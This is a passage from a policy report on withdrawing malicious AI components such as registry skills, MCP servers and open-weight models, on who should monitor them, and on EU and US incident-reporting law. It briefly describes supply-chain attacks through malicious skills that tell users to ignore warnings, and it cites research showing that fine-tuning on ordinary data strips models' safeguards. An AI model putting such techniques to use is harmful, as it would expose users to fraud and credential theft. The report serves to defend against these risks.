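ClawHub's moderators now have more precise tools. A copy of their instructions, Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, lists commands for hiding a skill, revoking a single version, deleting a skill and banning its publisher, but none for disabling copies that users have installed. Koi's free tool, Clawdex, checks a user's installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but it helps only people who have heard about the problem or are careful enough to install it in advance.

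Users also get limited notice. OpenClaw publicly discloses security flaws in ClawHub itself if users need to act, for example by changing passwords. This policy covers malicious content that reaches users because the platform failed, but it isn't clear whether this includes malicious skills that the scanners missed.

### How many copies remain in use

Suppose people install a malicious skill 500 times a day, and the registry delists it after six days. There are then 3,000 copies. If the registry notifies all the users and 40% of them remove the skill, 1,800 copies remain:

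*copies left = installs per day × days available × (1 − share removed)*

*500 × 6 × (1 − 0.4) = 1,800*

With these numbers, delisting the skill one day earlier would leave 300 fewer copies. Raising the removal rate from 40% to 50% would have the same effect.

Which improvement prevents more harm depends on when the harm happens. The table also gives the number of copy-days (one copy in use for one day). The count runs from the first install to 30 days after delisting. It assumes that the notice goes out on the day of delisting, unless otherwise noted in the table, and that users act on it immediately.

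| Scenario | Copies installed | Copies left | Copy-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3,000 | 1,800 | 63,000 |
| Registry delists after three days | 1,500 | 900 | 29,250 |
| 80% of users remove their copies | 3,000 | 600 | 27,000 |
| Notice goes out a week late | 3,000 | 1,800 | 71,400 |
| No notice, and nobody removes a copy | 3,000 | 3,000 | 99,000 |

If the skill steals passwords the first time it runs, the number of copies installed matters most. Halving the time before delisting halves the number of thefts, while a higher removal rate prevents none. Notifying victims is still urgent, because they may be able to change their passwords before the thief uses them.

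If the skill instead does a little damage every day, for example by redirecting an occasional payment, copy-days are a better measure. Doubling the removal rate then helps slightly more than halving the time before delisting. Sending the notice a week late leads to less damage than sending one that everyone ignores.

Suppose the six days before delisting consist of four days before anyone reports the skill, a day and a half of triage, and half a day to delist it. Even if the registry delisted the skill as soon as it received the report, people would already have installed 2,000 copies. A registry in this position should first work on finding malicious skills sooner, then on speeding up its triage.

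Defenders have much less time to respond when a package is popular. At the average rate in the LiteLLM attack, about 780 downloads a minute, an attack would reach 3,000 downloads in under four minutes. No human triage is that quick, so a waiting period before installation offers better protection.

The 40% removal rate is an assumption. To measure the real rate, a registry would need host applications to report how many copies of each version are in use before and after a notice. The registry could also use those counts to learn which kinds of notice work. For example, a warning inside the bookkeeper's assistant will probably reach more users than a post on the registry's blog.

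### Hosted and downloadable models

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it by switching it off, because the model runs only on servers the developer controls. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A developer could withdraw a dangerous model in the same way, although this case wasn't a recall of a defective product. Restoring a hosted model is relatively simple, because users don't have to reinstall anything.

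The drawback of withdrawing a hosted model is that every application built on it loses it at once, including those where it was doing no harm. If the bookkeeper's firm depended on such a model, it would need a second model ready, or someone who could process the invoices by hand.

A developer that releases a model's weights can delete them from a hub but can't delete the copies people have downloaded. Neither Alibaba nor the freelancer who fine-tuned the bookkeeper's Qwen model could stop it. The Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies would need years to remove the Chinese open-weight models they were adopting (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs were arguing for restrictions on these models, so they had a reason to emphasize the difficulty. But a company would have to find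 every copy, choose a replacement and retest each system that used the old model, which could easily take a long time.

Warnings about downloadable models don't seem to reach many of the people who use them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads that a security database had flagged for an unsafe file format. They found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, and 82 applications on Hugging Face that used it. None of the code patterns they analysed showed developers verifying where a flagged model came from or making its files safe before loading them. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, but the same users would probably overlook a notice about a model that was. Incomplete lineage records would make it even harder to notify people using models derived from it.

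Remote MCP servers fall in between. The student can switch off the bank server for everyone, but the registry can only delist it, and the bookkeeper's assistant will keep calling it because it has already saved the server's address. If a publisher is malicious, the host application or the company that hosts the server has to cut the connection.

Downloadable components do have an advantage here, because nobody can take them away from users by mistake or to pressure those users. A firm that runs its own copy can also investigate a reported defect and decide for itself whether to stop using the model.

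### Wrongful removal and appeals

Acting quickly on reports and alarms means sometimes removing harmless components. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on new PyPI packages for 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms were wrong. A person can easily check two false alarms a day, but a registry that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about 730 harmless packages a year.

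Some wrongly flagged components would not be a great loss. *MalGuard* (2025), another detector, raised false alarms about 31 packages on PyPI, of which 25 were test demos and six were pranks. But a single false alarm about the bookkeeper's mailbox server could interrupt work at every firm that uses it.

Even experts can misjudge a component's purpose. In November 2025, the security company Veracode reported an npm package that seemed designed to steal GitHub's credentials. GitHub then explained that its own security team had made the package to test GitHub's defences, according to Hackread's *Fake NPM Package With 206K Downloads Targeted GitHub for Credentials* (2025). Quarantining the package before GitHub's explanation would still have been reasonable, because it looked like a real attack and a quarantine is easy to reverse.

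PyPI's administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one, whose owner had removed code that broke PyPI's rules. So few restorations suggest that the administrators made few mistakes, but some mistakes may have gone uncorrected because honest owners never objected. Quarantine applied to whole projects, so if an attacker had taken over an established package, users would also have lost access to its older, safe releases. ClawHub avoids this with a command that revokes a single version and makes a safe version the default if one exists.

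Automatic rules can also be abused. Under ClawHub's three-report rule, a competitor with three accounts could have hidden an honest publisher's skill. PyPI considered requiring at least one report from a trusted researcher before an automatic quarantine. That would be harder to abuse, but slower if no researcher was looking.

Publishers on ClawHub can request a new scan or appeal, and OpenClaw says it can lift a hold when it confirms a false alarm. When moderators reverse a ban, they restore the skills it had hidden, but the publisher's access tokens stay revoked. A good appeals process would set a deadline for a decision and give the case to someone who hadn't made the original one. It would also tell users when a component was safe again, since many will remember only the warning.

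### The power to disable installed copies

A host application could withdraw dangerous components far more completely by disabling them remotely. If it reached 95% of the 3,000 copies in the earlier example on the day of delisting, only 150 would remain instead of 1,800. It could also reach users who never read security notices.

Whoever has the power to withdraw unsafe components can also switch off harmless ones on thousands of computers. An attacker with a moderator's stolen password could disable security tools just before an attack. A government could order the operator to disable software it disliked, as governments already do with app stores. A mistake could be just as disruptive. If a moderator entered the wrong content hash, every firm that used the affected component might be unable to pay its suppliers that day.

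The operator could reduce these risks by requiring two people to approve each order, restricting the order to exact content hashes, and publishing it with a reason. The system should be able to stop a component but not delete it or install a replacement, because an attacker who could install replacements could spread malware to every user. Immediate disabling is easy to justify when a component is confirmed to be stealing passwords. If a server occasionally returns a wrong balance, a warning would usually be enough, and the firm could decide when to switch.

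The hardest choice is whether users should be able to override the order. An override protects the bookkeeper's firm from a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown, but attackers could exploit it. ClawHavoc worked by persuading people to run commands themselves, and a malicious skill could also tell them to ignore the warning. One compromise is to let only a firm's IT administrator override the order, though this does little for people who manage their own computers.

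## Who is responsible for monitoring

Everyone who could monitor AI components has some reason to leave the work to somebody else. NIST's monitoring report left open who should do the monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) matches unsolved problems to the groups best placed to work on them, such as developers, deployers and regulators. But it leaves out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable, and its summary doesn't list registry operators among those groups.

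### What each candidate can see and change

| Candidate | Can see | Can change | Gains from looking | Gains from not looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component author | Its own code, bug reports and requests to any server it runs | The next version | Fewer faults, better reputation | Less unpaid work, no evidence of fault |
| Base-model developer | Its own tests and the use of models it hosts | Future models and access to hosted ones | Early warning of flaws that derivatives share | Can treat derivatives as other people's problem |
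| Registry operator | Versions, publishers, downloads and complaints for many components | Listings, warnings and publishers' accounts | Users' trust | More listings, fewer disputes, less risk of liability |
| Deploying organization | The full configuration, the logs and the damage | Which components it uses and what they may do | Fewer losses of its own | Lower costs, nothing to tell customers |
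| Public authority | What others report or must hand over | Legal duties, fines and access to the market | Less harm to the public | Lower costs, fewer fights with industry |

A registry operator can compare thousands of components but rarely learns what happened after they were installed. The deploying organization sees the damage, but it can study only its own case.

The law can discourage registries from monitoring what they host. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material that users upload, as long as the company doesn't know about it or removes it promptly after finding out. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a registry not to inspect its contents too closely. The Act partly addresses this by letting companies keep their protection when they investigate voluntarily, but they still have to act on what they find.

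### One fraud with three causes

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm adds a payments agent published by a consultancy. The agent pays any invoice under $5,000 if the model finds nothing wrong and the bank server recognizes the supplier.

The original Qwen model usually stopped to ask when an invoice gave new bank details. The freelancer's training examples never included such a question, and the fine-tuned model rarely asks. The student has also updated the bank server to accept near matches, so that typos no longer make lookups fail. A fraudster then sends a $4,800 invoice from "Northfield Papers" with new bank details. The server matches the name to a real supplier, Northfield Paper. The model doesn't ask about the new details, and the agent pays.

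Now suppose the same thing happens at 400 firms, which lose $1.92 million between them. Alibaba and the freelancer see nothing, because the model runs on the firms' own computers. The student's logs contain 400 near matches among many thousands of lookups, but not the payments that followed. Any complaints go to three registries, since the model, the server and the agent are listed in different places. The police may hear about some of the thefts, but they probably won't learn which software versions were involved.

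Each firm has the records to work out what happened, but a firm that lost $4,800 has little reason to pay $6,000 for an investigation that won't recover the money. Split among all 400 firms, the same investigation would cost each firm $15. This is a good reason to have someone other than the individual firms compare cases.

Repairing the fault is a separate job. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In this case, that is probably the consultancy, which could make its agent ask a person to approve any new bank details. This approval step would protect users whichever model and server they chose. The student could also label near matches as uncertain, and the freelancer could warn users that the model asks fewer questions than the original.

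A sensible division of responsibility would have deploying organizations keep records and report harm, registries compare the reports, and authors repair their components. A public authority would step in when one of them refused to act or had disappeared. Parties that share responsibility may blame each other, so each needs a specific task and a deadline.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives most monitoring duties to the *provider* of a high-risk AI system. The provider is roughly whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness, and some medical devices.

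Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to monitor combinations of systems. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights, to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread incident or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

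*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73 of the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance also explains how serious-incident reports fit with reporting duties under other EU laws.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

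| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk rules start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk rules start for regulated products, such as medical devices |

The amendment doesn't delay Articles 72 and 73, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028. The monitoring duties will therefore probably have little practical effect before then.

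Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether an update to a remote server that somebody else runs would count as such a change.

Two other parts of the amendment affect how easily officials could compare incidents. The Commission will no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans, and providers get a voluntary one instead. This gives them more flexibility but may make their data harder to combine. The amendment also sends some incident reports to the Commission's AI Office, mainly when one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A high-risk system that a firm assembles from other people's components would normally stay with national authorities, which must notify the Commission of serious incidents, so some pooling of incident data should still happen.

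Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report "without undue delay". The duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. To reduce the fear of reporting, the Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

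### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests treating them as one if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) that the model processes. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters doesn't change how many there are, so we can just compare tokens. Suppose the developer trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, and the freelancer fine-tuned it on 15,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times:

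*threshold = 18 trillion / 3 = 6 trillion tokens*

*freelancer's training = 15,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 45 million tokens*

The freelancer would have to do about 130,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Fraser and colleagues substantially weakened two models' safeguards with fewer than 15,000 ordinary questions and answers.

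Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that suit a policy's purpose, and mention the number of users as an alternative to computing power. For monitoring components, how widely a model is used is probably the better measure, because a small change to a popular model can affect more people than a large change to an obscure one.

### Suppliers, registries and California's incident law

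The AI Act also covers some suppliers. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act, and the amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. Tools and components published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose models aren't. The exemption spares volunteers from negotiating with every company that uses their work, but the provider may know less about exempt components than about those covered by an agreement.

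A registry that stores what publishers upload is probably a hosting service under the Digital Services Act. If so, it must let anyone report illegal material, and explain its decision when it removes something. Larger platforms must also handle complaints and give priority to reports from approved experts. Marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses must check who the sellers are. If such a marketplace learns that a product was illegal, it must tell consumers who bought it in the past six months, provided it has their contact details.

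That last duty resembles a recall notice, but it probably applies to few registries of AI components. Most components are free, many publishers aren't businesses, and the smallest platforms are exempt. The bookkeeper's firm isn't a consumer either. The Act also forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. And a bank server that accepts near matches is not clearly illegal, unlike a skill that steals passwords.

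California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, if someone is injured or killed as a result, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Northfield fraud would be far too small to qualify, even with 400 victims. Members of the public can also report incidents.

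### Components that fall between the rules

None of these laws would require anyone to monitor the bookkeeper's assistant as a whole.

| Component | Why the rules mostly miss it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Too little training to make the freelancer a model provider |
| Bank server | A tool that isn't part of a high-risk system |
| Invoice-matching skill | A page of instructions, which probably isn't an AI system or a model |
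| Payments agent | An AI system, but paying invoices isn't a listed high-risk use |
| Whole assistant | Its only complete records belong to a firm with no duty under these laws to report the loss |

If the firm used similar components to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to monitor it from December 2027. The rules that apply to a component depend on how people use it, so those who run a registry often can't tell which rules apply to the components they list.

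Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, fills part of the gap. Its reporting rules, due to start in September 2026, require makers of commercial software to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. These rules could cover the software company's mailbox server, but probably not the student's bank server if the student publishes it for free and not as a business.

Ordinary liability law may still make someone pay for the fraud. But a victim would first have to show who was at fault, which is difficult when three components contributed to the loss.

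Not every gap needs a new law. Most components do little harm, and full monitoring duties for a page of invoice instructions would be excessive. The most important gap is that nobody is required to compare the reports that different firms and registries already hold.

### The Paris Call and the US framework

Governments have promised to share more information about AI incidents. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describes rapid alerts as essential.

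The declaration's signers only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline for an alert system and doesn't specify who would run it.

The number of signers depends on the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had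 not signed, and that the declaration set no shared limits on risk.

Hugging Face is the signer most relevant to components because it runs a registry. The signers accept that everyone in the AI ecosystem is responsible according to their role, but the declaration gives registries no specific tasks. Developers of advanced models acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards and promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", but that excludes every copy somebody has downloaded.

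The US government has focused on individual models before release. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The analysis argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Unlike an incident alert, early access lets officials look for dangerous abilities before anyone can misuse them. But it can't show them what happens months later, after strangers have fine-tuned a model and connected it to new tools.

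The two approaches could work well together, since one looks for problems before release and the other shares warnings afterwards. But both mainly cover the most advanced models. The Northfield fraud involved a small fine-tuned model, a student's server and a consultancy's agent, so both would probably have missed it.

### The case for a central monitoring body

A central body could monitor populations of AI components by collecting reports from registries, host applications and deploying organizations, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects.

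Pooling reports would make rare harms much easier to find. Suppose the 400 defrauded firms are spread across the EU and 6% of them report the loss, a typical reporting rate for drug side effects. That makes 24 reports, an average of less than one for each of the 27 member countries. A national official would see an ordinary case of invoice fraud, while a central body could notice that 24 victims used the same three components.

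It could do so only if the reports identified components in the same way. The freelancer's model might have one name on Hugging Face and another on a mirror, and people rename copied skills. A central body could give each version a common identifier, based on its content hash where possible. It would have no listings of its own to protect, and it could also investigate components whose authors had vanished.

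### The case against one

Such a body would be expensive, because it would need investigators as well as a database.

Privacy is a more serious objection. To find dangerous combinations, the body would need to know which components people use together. Anyone who stole that information could look up every firm with a vulnerable server. A government could use it to find people who run models it dislikes.

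A central body would also have a lot of power, especially if host applications automatically blocked whatever it called unsafe. And everyone would depend on its funding. For example, security teams around the world use the CVE Program's common identification numbers for publicly known software flaws. The program nearly lost its US government funding in April 2025, before officials extended the contract at the last minute.

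Registration and reporting could hurt small open-source authors most. If this work took five hours a year for each of the 49,562 records in the official MCP registry, the total would be about 248,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 140 people. A large company could handle its share, but the student might stop publishing the bank server, or share it somewhere nobody monitors.

Supporters of a central body can reasonably reply to the objection about small authors that most of the work doesn't need to involve them, because host applications can record versions automatically and registries can compute hashes. Any remaining duties could apply only to popular components. On ClawHub, covering only the most downloaded tenth of skills would still cover almost half of the use, and would exempt nine out of ten authors if each had one skill. But a malicious skill can become popular within days,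 so registries would still need to scan less popular skills too.

The body would also be less dangerous if it could only investigate and publish warnings, and left removal decisions to registries and users. The privacy objection is harder to answer. Collecting less data and deleting it sooner would limit the damage from a theft, but a single database would still attract thieves.

### Federated monitoring

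Registries could instead keep their own data and share only totals. The FDA's Sentinel System works similarly. Health insurers and other partners keep patients' records on their own computers, run the FDA's queries there, and send back mostly summary results.

The ratios used to find signals in user reports suit this approach, because the counts behind them can simply be added up. Suppose three registries each have ten reports about the payments agent, two of which concern fraudulent payments. Each also has 1,000 reports about other components, including ten about fraudulent payments. No registry has the three fraud reports that many analyses require. Together they have 6 out of 30 for the agent and 30 out of 3,000 for everything else:

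*combined PRR = (6 / 30) / (30 / 3,000) = 20*

The agent clearly deserves an investigation, and nobody has had to share an individual report.

However, adding up reports can count the same theft more than once. If the same two victims complained to all three registries, the six reports would represent only two thefts. The host application could give each incident a random number, so that registries could spot duplicates without learning who the victim was. The registries would also have to agree on what counts as a fraudulent payment. If their usual rates of fraud reports differed widely, an analyst should compare the agent with other components within each registry before combining the results.

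A federated system also needs its members to cooperate. A registry operator who fears bad publicity could refuse to answer queries or answer them slowly, and malicious components might then gather in that registry. The law may therefore need to require the largest registries to take part, while small ones could join voluntarily.

The best arrangement is probably a small public office that maintains common identifiers, sends queries to the registries and passes on urgent warnings, but doesn't hold the underlying reports. It should have more than one funder, so that it doesn't depend on a single government. It would also need to accept reports directly from people who got a component outside any registry, such as a bookkeeper who copied a skill from a colleague's folder.
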